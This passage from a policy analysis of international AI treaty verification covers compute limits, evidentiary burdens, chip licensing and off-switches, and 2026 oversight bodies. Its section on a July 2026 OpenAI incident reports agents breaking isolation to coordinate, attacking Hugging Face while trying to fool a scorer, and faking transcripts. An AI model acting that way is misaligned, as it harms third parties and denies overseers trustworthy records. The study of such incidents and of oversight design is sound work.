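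OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An inspectorate would need the right to publish without the tested party's permission.

Good behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. That model would count as an improvement under a treaty that only set a maximum rate of detected cheating.

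Some of these problems may shrink as testing improves. Scher and Thiergart write that the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. They warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if inspectors are sure they have the right model.

### Limits that go out of date

Computation limits avoid these problems with testing, but a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would need:

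| Years from now | Computation needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After five years, anyone could train such a model without approval. Sixteen H100 chips could train one in about three days, based on the draft's estimate of chip speeds.

The draft would restrict research into better algorithms to slow this trend, and if this worked, the limits would last longer. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same 2024 research. Another invention like it could make a limit obsolete before the next annual review.

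Experts could react fastest. Under the draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless a council of governments approves it, and each council member has a veto. A company could postpone a training run for a month and hope that its government blocks the change. Letting the experts make permanent changes would solve this, but they would be rewriting the obligation that states had accepted.

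A political organ has more authority to do that, and it doesn't have to give every member a veto. The members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers, and this binds even those that voted against it. The change normally takes effect after six months. On the trend above, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by about 42 percent in that time.

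The treaty could also divide its limit by three every year unless the members voted to stop, so nobody could block a revision by doing nothing. But the drafters might choose the wrong number. If the computation needed fell by only half each year, a limit divided by three each year would be more than seven times too strict after five years. Tying the limit to measured progress would correct for this, but somebody would have to choose the tests and decide how to score them.

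An automatic schedule seems the best default of the three, because delay favours whoever wants to exceed the limit. Experts could still have temporary power to respond to sudden breakthroughs, preferably for more than 30 days.

Whoever changes the limit, the treaty needs a rule for runs already under way. Suppose a company is 20 days into an approved 30-day run of 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP when the limit drops to 5 × 10²³. The company has already used 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it is over the new limit before it hears of the change. The inspectors might fairly order it to stop, but finding it in breach would be absurd.

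### When the evidence is unclear

Baker and colleagues suggest five responses to ambiguous evidence, in increasing order of cost and severity:

1. The monitors ask for clarification. Studies of arms control have found that permanent commissions, where experts from both sides meet regularly, help with this.
2. They investigate the suspicious site, company or activity more closely, for example by taking more random samples. Since this is a burden, it also gives companies a reason to keep good records.
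3. They use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. A sealed test might release more than a "yes" or "no", and in the end foreign inspectors might read the code.
4. In extreme cases, they demand that some or all of the chips be switched off during the investigation.
5. The states that enforce the treaty impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability.

The last response may seem unfair to a state whose guilt has not been shown. Baker and colleagues want to deter states from combining several ambiguous violations into a significant one. This reasoning makes sense for a repeated pattern, but a single unclear reading is a poor reason to penalise anyone.

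Asking first does little harm if the answer comes quickly. The MIRI draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

More inspection helps when the doubt is about facts. Suppose that 20 of 400 data centres are breaking the limit, and that a test flags 95 percent of those and 5 percent of the ones that are complying. It will flag 19 data centres of each kind, so a flagged data centre has only a 50 percent chance of being in breach. If a second, equally accurate test also flags it, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, the chance rises to 95 percent. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level of confidence that a monitor might accept, which two positive tests would meet but one would not. More tests wouldn't help if the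 doubt were about what the agreement means, such as whether text from another model counts towards the limit.

If doubts remain after the inspections, the draft puts the burden of proof on whoever operates the chips. The operator must switch them off if the technical body can't get enough assurance about their use. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

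An estimate can also hide the burden. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, monitors assume that a company does its declared work efficiently and treat any remaining chip time as unexplained. Suppose the company with 2,000 chips uses 1.44 million chip-hours at 15 percent utilisation and honestly declares the resulting 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Monitors who assume 40 percent utilisation would calculate that the work needed only 540,000 chip-hours. The other 900,000 would be enough for a secret run of 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an honest but inefficient company would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues propose using a realistic estimate of utilisation and helping honest companies to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

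If the accuser bears the burden of proof, monitors who can only say that utilisation was between 15 and 21 percent can't prove a breach. States may then learn to operate inside the margin of error.

Monitors could at least convey what they know by grading a suspected breach as unlikely, unresolved, likely or established. Some investigators of chemical attacks already do something similar when they report only "reasonable grounds" for a conclusion. But governments would have to agree in advance what follows from each grade, because otherwise a state's allies will treat "unresolved" as innocent and its rivals will treat it as guilty.

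Requiring the company to explain is a fairer way to deal with missing facts, since it has logs that the monitors lack. The treaty would also have to require the company to keep those logs. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to explain could itself count as a violation, as under nuclear safeguards. The main drawback is that a full explanation may reveal trade secrets.

Monitors should probably ask the company for an explanation first, then inspect whatever it leaves open, and then publish a graded finding. It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on the company for facts that only it can record, such as utilisation. But the company shouldn't be found in breach because it read an unclear word in the treaty differently from the monitors. A ruling on the word's meaning could apply from the next training run.

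### Do precise rules make interpretation unnecessary?

Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret vague language. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

That treaty's history gives their argument only partial support. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton cap. Both governments knew what the cap meant, but they disagreed about how to calculate an explosion's size from distant seismograph readings, because the geology made a test in Kazakhstan look larger than an equal one in Nevada. They had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so someone had to judge whether a breach was slight and unintended. The treaty did not enter into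 force until 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure the tests.

The number did make some cases easy, since nobody could have defended a one-megaton test. In the example with 2,000 chips, a run at 40 percent utilisation is also easy. Even if the monitors excluded a quarter of its operations as repeats, the run would still exceed the limit by more than 50 percent. Under a ban on "dangerous training", even this case would be open to argument.

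But a precise rule also shows a developer that wants to cheat exactly what to avoid. The developer can follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose by splitting up its runs or moving work into data generation. Baker and colleagues say that a limit on FLOP or on a test score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They recommend cautious limits and regular reassessment where nobody can target the harm precisely.

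The MIRI draft also combines numerical limits with other rules. Runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the draft restricts research that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. It creates a division to "interpret and clarify" which research the restriction covers and to answer researchers' questions. Its article on training has no similar procedure for a company that wants to know whether 120 linked stages count as one run.

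## Can AI verification be kept apart from enforcement?

A company that splits its training into 120 linked stages can argue with an inspector about whether they count as one run. If the manufacturer had built the chips to add the stages together and stop at the limit, the training would halt before the company could argue its case. Engineers have proposed chips that work roughly like this. Such a chip would combine the fact-finding, interpretation and correction that treaties usually assign to different bodies.

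### From licence to shutdown

One such design is offline licensing, a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature in or attached to a chip that records, reports or limits how the chip is used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides offline licensing into a licence, a meter and a "throttling action". The licence is a digital file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip doesn't need an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the system a "pause button" because governments could stop AI development by not renewing licences, even for chips already in use.

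Suppose a treaty body approves a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP on 2,000 chips:

1. The treaty body gives each chip a licence for 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The licence names the chip and carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
2. The chip checks the signature, using information that the manufacturer stored in it permanently.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work.
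4. The chip compares the count with the licence.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows drastically until the operator installs a new licence.

If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and reaches 40 percent of it, the licences run out after about eleven and a half days. Each step has a counterpart under nuclear safeguards:

| Step | Function | Who does the equivalent for nuclear material? |
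|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to license | Interpretation, in advance | Governments and the IAEA, when they negotiate the safeguards agreement |
| Checking the signature | Fact-finding | Inspectors who check a state's records |
| Counting the work | Fact-finding | Inspectors who measure the material |
| Comparing the count with the licence | Interpretation (applying the rule) | The Board of Governors |
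| Shutting the chip down | Coercive correction | The Security Council, if it can agree |

The last step, shutting down the chip, is coercive even though the state agreed to use such chips, because the state may object to a particular shutdown and cannot reverse it by objecting.

The chip can only compare numbers, so people have to do all the difficult interpretation beforehand, including choosing what the chip counts. One researcher recommends clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. But cycles also pass while a chip waits for data. If the treaty body converts FLOP into cycles assuming 40 percent utilisation and a company reaches only 20 percent, its chips will stop halfway through the approved run. A human inspector could hear the company's explanation and check its logs before deciding anything.

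Some rules can't be turned into a number. *Resourced Authority* (2026) says a device can deliver "facts, not semantics". It can show that a particular model used a particular amount of computation, but not that the result was harmful. A limit on FLOP could conceivably be enforced automatically, but people would still have to judge whether a ban on "dangerous training" had been broken.

### A device that only reports

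The same meter could sign its measurements and leave the chip running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls these signed measurements "receipts". If three groups of chips each contributed 2 × 10²³ FLOP to a model, the device could combine their receipts into one statement that the model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing the exact total. Other governments would read the statement and decide what to do. The owner could refuse to provide it, which would look suspicious but wouldn't stop the work.

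It is harder to be sure that a reporting device will continue only to report. The design by Petrie and colleagues puts a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, in an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor's software determines whether it only issues receipts or also blocks work. Petrie and colleagues say that a device that can check a claim by itself can probably also enforce a rule about that claim. A government that has agreed only to reporting would therefore want to know who can update the software.

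Some instruments don't have this problem. A probe that measures a chip's electric current, like the one in Kimpson's experiment, cannot switch the chip off. Its readings may be less informative than a receipt, but a government can inspect the wiring to confirm that nobody abroad can use the probe to stop its computers, which is easier than checking a promise about software.

### What existed in 2026

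*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. Seven of them show the pattern:

| Mechanism | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Reports | Companies already collect them |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Restrains | In wide use |
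| Inspecting data centres | Reports | Could begin now |
| Estimating a chip's location with software | Reports | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Secure meters on chips | Reports | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Off-switches built into chips | Restrains | Needs research |
| Training runs that start only when several governments sign | Restrains | Speculative; no prototype |

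Some pieces of a licensing system already exist. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but its engineers designed them for finding faults, and according to the review they are weak against a determined cheat. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences to unlock features of a chip they already own. This shows that licensing can work commercially, but those customers have little reason to attack it, and a state that wants to escape a treaty would try much harder.

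*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, so that a cheater would have to defeat many of them. It concedes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the hardware already in use takes longer. The April 2026 review cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when the review appeared, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

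Tools that only report could arrive much sooner than tools that block. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers methods that companies and the US government could introduce within about a year, and says they could also help to monitor an international agreement. For the next few years, then, governments will probably have devices that report but none that block, whichever they prefer.

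The review's categories also show how hard it is to separate verification from enforcement. Its "verification" category includes a licence whose expiry slows or stops a chip, and its "enforcement" category includes much the same thing.

### A warning about double use

Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that are also enforcement tools. Their example is a "compliance-locked" chip, which won't run work that breaks the agreement. Such a lock could prevent violations, but a hostile government might use it against a rival, for instance by withholding licences during a trade dispute.

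Baker and colleagues still take the idea of expiring chip licences seriously because it would help with hidden data centres. Monitors who fear that a state has 10,000 secret chips normally have to find them, but if the chips stop working without a fresh licence, the monitors don't have to know where they are. Enforcement then makes up for a failure of fact-finding, which is a strong reason not to keep the two apart.

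Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. They also mention a compromise in which the inspected state's own chips issue the licences while the monitors watch all communication with those chips, so the monitors would know about every licence but couldn't refuse one. A hidden data centre would still need licences to run, and issuing them would reveal it to the monitors. The main worry is sabotage, since a state whose licensing chips failed would lose the use of all its other chips. To guard against this, they suggest keeping spare licensing chips in highly secure places.

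### How shared approval works

Digital signatures make shared approval fairly simple in principle. Each government holds its own secret key, and the chips accept a licence only if it carries enough valid signatures. But it matters a great deal whether the governments' agreement is needed to run a chip or to stop one.

Petrie and colleagues point out that a stop signal sent by several governments isn't a reliable way to shut down a chip, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. A dependable off-switch has to work by expiry. The chip stops unless somebody renews its licence, so not renewing it amounts to enforcement.

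If there are n governments and a licence needs k signatures, then n − k + 1 governments can stop a chip by refusing to sign. With five governments:

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to stop | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One friendly government can keep an offender's chips running |
| 3 | 3 | A majority can act together against a minority |
| 5 | 1 | Any one government can shut down another's chips |

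If every government has to sign each licence, any one of them can stop everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. To do what Baker and colleagues recommend, a treaty should require few signatures for a licence, so that many governments have to withhold theirs before a chip stops. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the same point about a system where any one major state's signature is enough. But the accused state may be one of those states and sign for itself. Even if the treaty excludes its signature, an ally can sign instead and keep the chips running, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect an ally.

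A device that applied the same fixed rules to everyone would need fewer decisions about individual states. The governments would still have to update the rules as AI changes. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring a small group of major states to approve every update unanimously. Each update would expire after, say, three months, and the chips would lock if nobody installed a valid replacement. A majority could extend the existing rules, so that one government couldn't cause everyone's chips to lock by blocking an update.

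A disagreement would then leave the existing rules in place and the chips running. This is better than a sudden shutdown, but the most risk-tolerant government would in effect decide how strict new rules can be. Aarne and Petrie also describe a worse case, in which a state that had secretly found a way around the device could refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state not bound by the rules.

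Majority voting on updates would prevent that, but a majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, or pressure a leading country to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) tested similar voting rules among parties deciding on changes to a model they shared. When two of three votes were enough, a change that harmed the third party passed. When the vote had to be unanimous and the data contained errors, a mistaken party blocked a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. These conflicts went away under a rule that let a veto stand only if a test house remeasured the disputed cases. These were computer experiments, and governments bargain over more than measurements, but a treaty could similarly require a government that withholds its signature to point to a fact that inspectors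 can check. This wouldn't help if the governments agreed on the facts but disagreed about what the treaty means.

Nobody has built a shared approval system for training runs. The April 2026 review lists questions that are still undecided, including who chooses the signatories, how they keep their keys and what happens if one of them doesn't answer. A treaty needs to settle that last question before it can safely use a licence that expires.

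### One control problem

Koopmanschap and Barten do not separate verification from enforcement. Their principle is that anyone with enough chips to violate an agreement must be under a "control regime". The regime must stop monitored facilities from breaking the agreement, bring new chips under monitoring, and find any existing chips that are hidden. Inspectors and off-switches both serve the first purpose, so Koopmanschap and Barten list them in the same table. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors and four include off-switches.

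A measure's "enforcement breaking point" is how small a violation can get before the measure stops working, and is usually expressed in FLOP. Satellite searches, for example, become unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, a site with 1,000 chips would do 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so satellites can't protect a limit of 10²⁴. They would be much more useful for a limit of 10²⁷, which even a site with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach. The strict limits in the proposals range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, so the value of satellite searches depends largely on which limit is chosen.

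As algorithms improve, the limit has to fall, which brings the breaking point closer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the other two parts of the regime to hold up better, because monitors can track each chip.

This approach is useful for finding gaps, but it makes the first part of the problem look easier than it is. Koopmanschap and Barten consider that part solvable because, if monitoring leaves doubts, somebody can cut the power to the whole data centre. They do not say who would give that order, what would justify it or how governments would settle a dispute about it. They also note that reliable monitoring could make full shutdowns unnecessary and so increase political support, which is a reason to develop the fact-finding first.

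### For and against automatic restraint

The main advantage of a built-in limit is that it acts before the harm is done. If a chip stops at 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody has to decide how to respond to a finished model that used more. The limit takes effect without a vote, so no ally can delay it. It also restrains a state that is willing to accept sanctions.

Automatic enforcement could also make an agreement harder to abandon. A government can leave an ordinary treaty and start a forbidden training run the next day. If its chips enforce the rules, it first has to bypass the restrictions or make new chips without them, which gives the other governments time to notice. Aarne and Petrie add that governments might accept less tracking and inspection of such chips, although some inspection would remain necessary because no enclosure is perfectly secure.

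The objection about contested findings is serious, as the company with 20 percent utilisation shows. Its chips would stop because of an assumption in the licence, and it would lose computing time while it appealed. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always allow some work, such as small jobs or running models that authorities have already approved. This would protect hospitals and ordinary businesses from much of the damage. But governments couldn't reliably correct a mistake in a permanent list of allowed work, and a cheat could keep using any loophole in it.

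Another problem is that whoever sets the rules can, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, "very cheaply exert great power" over how others use their chips. Countries that impose sanctions usually lose some trade, which discourages them from using sanctions over minor disputes, but they would lose almost nothing by refusing to sign a licence.

Governments may therefore reject monitoring that comes with an off-switch. In an invented example, ten governments are equally likely to break an agreement. A blocking device would stop 95 percent of violations where it is installed, but only four governments accept it. A reporting device would deter 60 percent, and nine accept it. Across all ten, the blocking device would prevent 38 percent of violations and the reporting device 54 percent. The real figures are unknown, and the blocking device would prevent more if eight governments accepted it. But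 the April 2026 review also says the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states will not accept a single authority with that much leverage.

It is also unclear whether automatic rules make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable, because each side could respond at once if the other cheated. Under automatic rules, a state that had secretly prepared a way around the limit could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked.

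A simplified version of their model shows why this head start matters. Suppose each side values the existing balance of power at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise gives a 75 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If a quick response cuts the chance of winning to 60 percent, cheating is worth only 0.81. The values are guesses, but the comparison suggests that leaving the other side free to respond may matter more than restraining both.

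Binding commitments are a possible compromise. Petrie and colleagues describe a device that lets a state lock its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and prove to others that it has done so. Two rivals could each do this on condition that the other did too. They could renew before the period ended, so that each would have warning if the other did not renew. Neither could switch off the other's chips, but any mistakes in the rules would stay in force until the period ended.

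### Is slow correction useless?

A procedure that takes fifteen months, as the IAEA Board's did over Iran, is clearly too slow to stop a training run that takes three months. Once the model exists, its developer can copy it, and an order to stop training will not undo that. Correction could still restrict how widely the state uses the model, since running it for millions of people takes many chips.

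Faster progress also makes a fixed deadline less useful every year. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days next year and 10 the year after on the same chips. A 30-day procedure could interrupt the 90-day run, but it would end after the 10-day run had finished.

But a fast response doesn't have to be automatic. Inspectors already at a data centre could cut its power within minutes if a small on-call panel told them to. The panel could order a pause of a few days and hear the company before deciding whether to extend it. If a three-day pause proved mistaken, the company would lose three days of computing, and the treaty could provide for compensation. Aarne and Petrie write that even this response would be too slow, and verification alone dangerous, if a state could gain a decisive advantage within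 hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could react. In 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible.

People can therefore probably act quickly enough at data centres that monitors know about, if governments give them the authority in advance. No inspector is there to switch off hidden chips, but expiring licences could disable them, and how quickly depends on how long each licence lasts. With a weekly licence, a refusal to renew takes effect within seven days, but governments have to agree to renewals 52 times a year.

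Aarne and Petrie suggest a use of licences that governments might find easier to accept. If a state reports some of its chips missing, other states can't tell whether it lost them or hid them. Governments could agree to stop licensing the missing chips. A state that really had lost them would have little reason to object. This would work only for chips built to require licences, and inspectors would still have to check the millions of AI chips already in use.

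## Which functions do AI oversight bodies have?

In 2026 no international body could switch off a country's AI chips, and hardly any could require access to them. Most outside examiners needed permission from an AI company or its government. The table covers the main bodies and arrangements at the end of November 2026, and three proposals. It leaves out ordinary national regulators, except the European Union's AI Office, which has powers the others lack.

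| Body | Fact-finding | Interpretation | Correction | Source of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Yes, for one incident | No | No | OpenAI's invitation |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | Whether the company's own safety claims hold | Advice | Agreements with the companies |
| White House accord | By outside auditors | No | No | The companies' pledge |
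| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, by testing models | No | Advice | Voluntary agreements with companies |
| UN scientific panel on AI | About the technology, not anyone's conduct | No | No | Mainly published research |
| Conference of the Parties, Council of Europe AI convention | Reads states' reports | Non-binding recommendations | Helps to settle disputes | Treaty |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | What each government tells the other | Each government for itself | Diplomacy | Each government's choice |
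| EU AI Office | Yes, with power to demand information | Yes, subject to the EU's courts | Orders and fines | EU law |
| *Proposed:* UN institution in the leaders' Call | "Enable verification" | Sets standards, but nobody is named to find a breach | Convenes states | Not settled |
| *Proposed:* body in the scientists' letter | Keeps a register of incidents | Sets standards, but nobody is named to find a breach | Not assigned | Not settled |
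| *Proposed:* coalition in the MIRI draft | Technical body, inspectors, intelligence agencies | Executive Council | Executive Council and individual states | Treaty |

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the system that supplied their software. About 700 then worked together to attack Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

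OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, look into what had happened. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

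Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible to solve. Agents given one of these looked for a way to fool the program that scored them. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked. An outsider could hardly have established this from the damage at Hugging Face, because the best evidence was in the agents' recorded reasoning.

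Those records were not entirely reliable, because the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small fakes. Nuclear inspectors plan for an operator who falsifies records, but an AI investigator also has to plan for an AI system that does so without the operator's knowledge. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

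The investigators could not demand anything, but OpenAI gave them more access over time. It had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back after their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After their second report pointed out gaps, it invited them again and provided a fuller set of transcripts. A company that wants an independent report to reassure people has a reason to fill such gaps, since the investigators will otherwise list them.

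OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation, excluding earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. METR could therefore report what the agents did but not whether OpenAI's remedy was good enough. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR was free to say whether these cuts mattered, and found that none did apart from those it noted in the text.

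METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing the problem. An inspectorate with a treaty right to return would have less reason to worry about this.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed some information. METR had no authority to decide whether OpenAI had broken any rule, and no treaty provided such a rule. By early October METR was investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's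 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The US Federal Trade Commission, which has its own domestic powers, had opened an investigation of the whole industry.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let such evaluators in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism.

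Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions instead, and it has begun with METR.

Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. These terms were hard to get, since both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish.

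In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence are missing.

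The redactions are more serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. When experts who have seen the evidence are unsure what it means, other experts need to see it too, rather than rely on METR's summary. The IAEA also keeps most of its inspection data confidential, but its inspectors answer to a Board of governments that can question them, and in 1993 the Board saw the satellite images of North Korea. METR has no equivalent board, but a small group of experts from several countries could review the evidence without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

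OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives some of the terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside the company for four months. They will test claims such as that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.
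- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run it can choose what to investigate.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers so that they can make improvements. This is closer to technical assistance than to supervision.

Apollo's assessment resembles nuclear safeguards because the company being assessed makes a declaration and outsiders check it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach in general, but warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Companies may also make claims that are easy to defend. An evaluator would then confirm them all, much as states can fully comply with a treaty that requires very little.

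Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also weakens interviews as evidence where they matter most, when an employee knows something that isn't in any document.

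Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't deliver the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says they fulfill its commitments under the White House accord, which he finds plausible. Altman's promise and the accord may require different things, and nobody is responsible for settling this dispute about interpretation.

The companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay directly for its evaluations. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company if they have other significant business with it. Accenture would score poorly on independence by Lang's standards for treaty experts. METR's payment arrangements are more independent, but it still needs the company's permission for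 access.

### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading AI models before their release, although Britain has no major AI developer of its own. The institute relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the Trump administration asked the two companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them.

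The institute was already losing some of its access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic had not let any organisation outside the United States test a model called Mythos 5.1. An American official defended the new request by saying that the developers were American companies and that the government treated every new frontier model this way.

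There is a reasonable case for such a review, because a model that is very good at hacking is risky to share, and a government may want to know what it can do before foreigners get access. But the British had no agreement with the United States to appeal to, only agreements with the companies. The United States only had to make a request, whereas a state that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice and explain why.

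In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats this as a reversal of the American policy, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

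The institute's job is to find facts, with or without American approval. It can tell a developer that a safeguard doesn't work, but it can't delay the model's release.

### Panels, conferences and hotlines

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and assess research without prescribing policies. On 21 September 2026 the panel released a brief on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, which needs their help because it has no right to see unpublished evidence.

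The panel studies the technology, not whether states have kept their promises, so its work isn't supervision in the strict sense. It could still make supervision easier. For example, if a treaty tied its limit on training compute to progress in algorithms, governments would need a neutral estimate of that progress, and they might trust the panel's estimate more than a rival state's.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join. Parties must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that, but the convention has no inspectors. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and it can choose how to deal with private companies. The Conference will therefore learn little about secret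 training runs.

The Conference's role in interpretation may be more important. It consists of the parties themselves and can make recommendations about what the convention means. If all the parties agreed on a reading, their agreement could count towards the convention's interpretation under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, while the statements of the ILO's experts did not. But it is difficult to get governments to agree on anything more precise than the text they have already signed.

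After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents. There is a nuclear precedent from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Such channels suit accidents because neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. They are much less useful for violations, since the government that knows most about a violation has the strongest reason not to report it.

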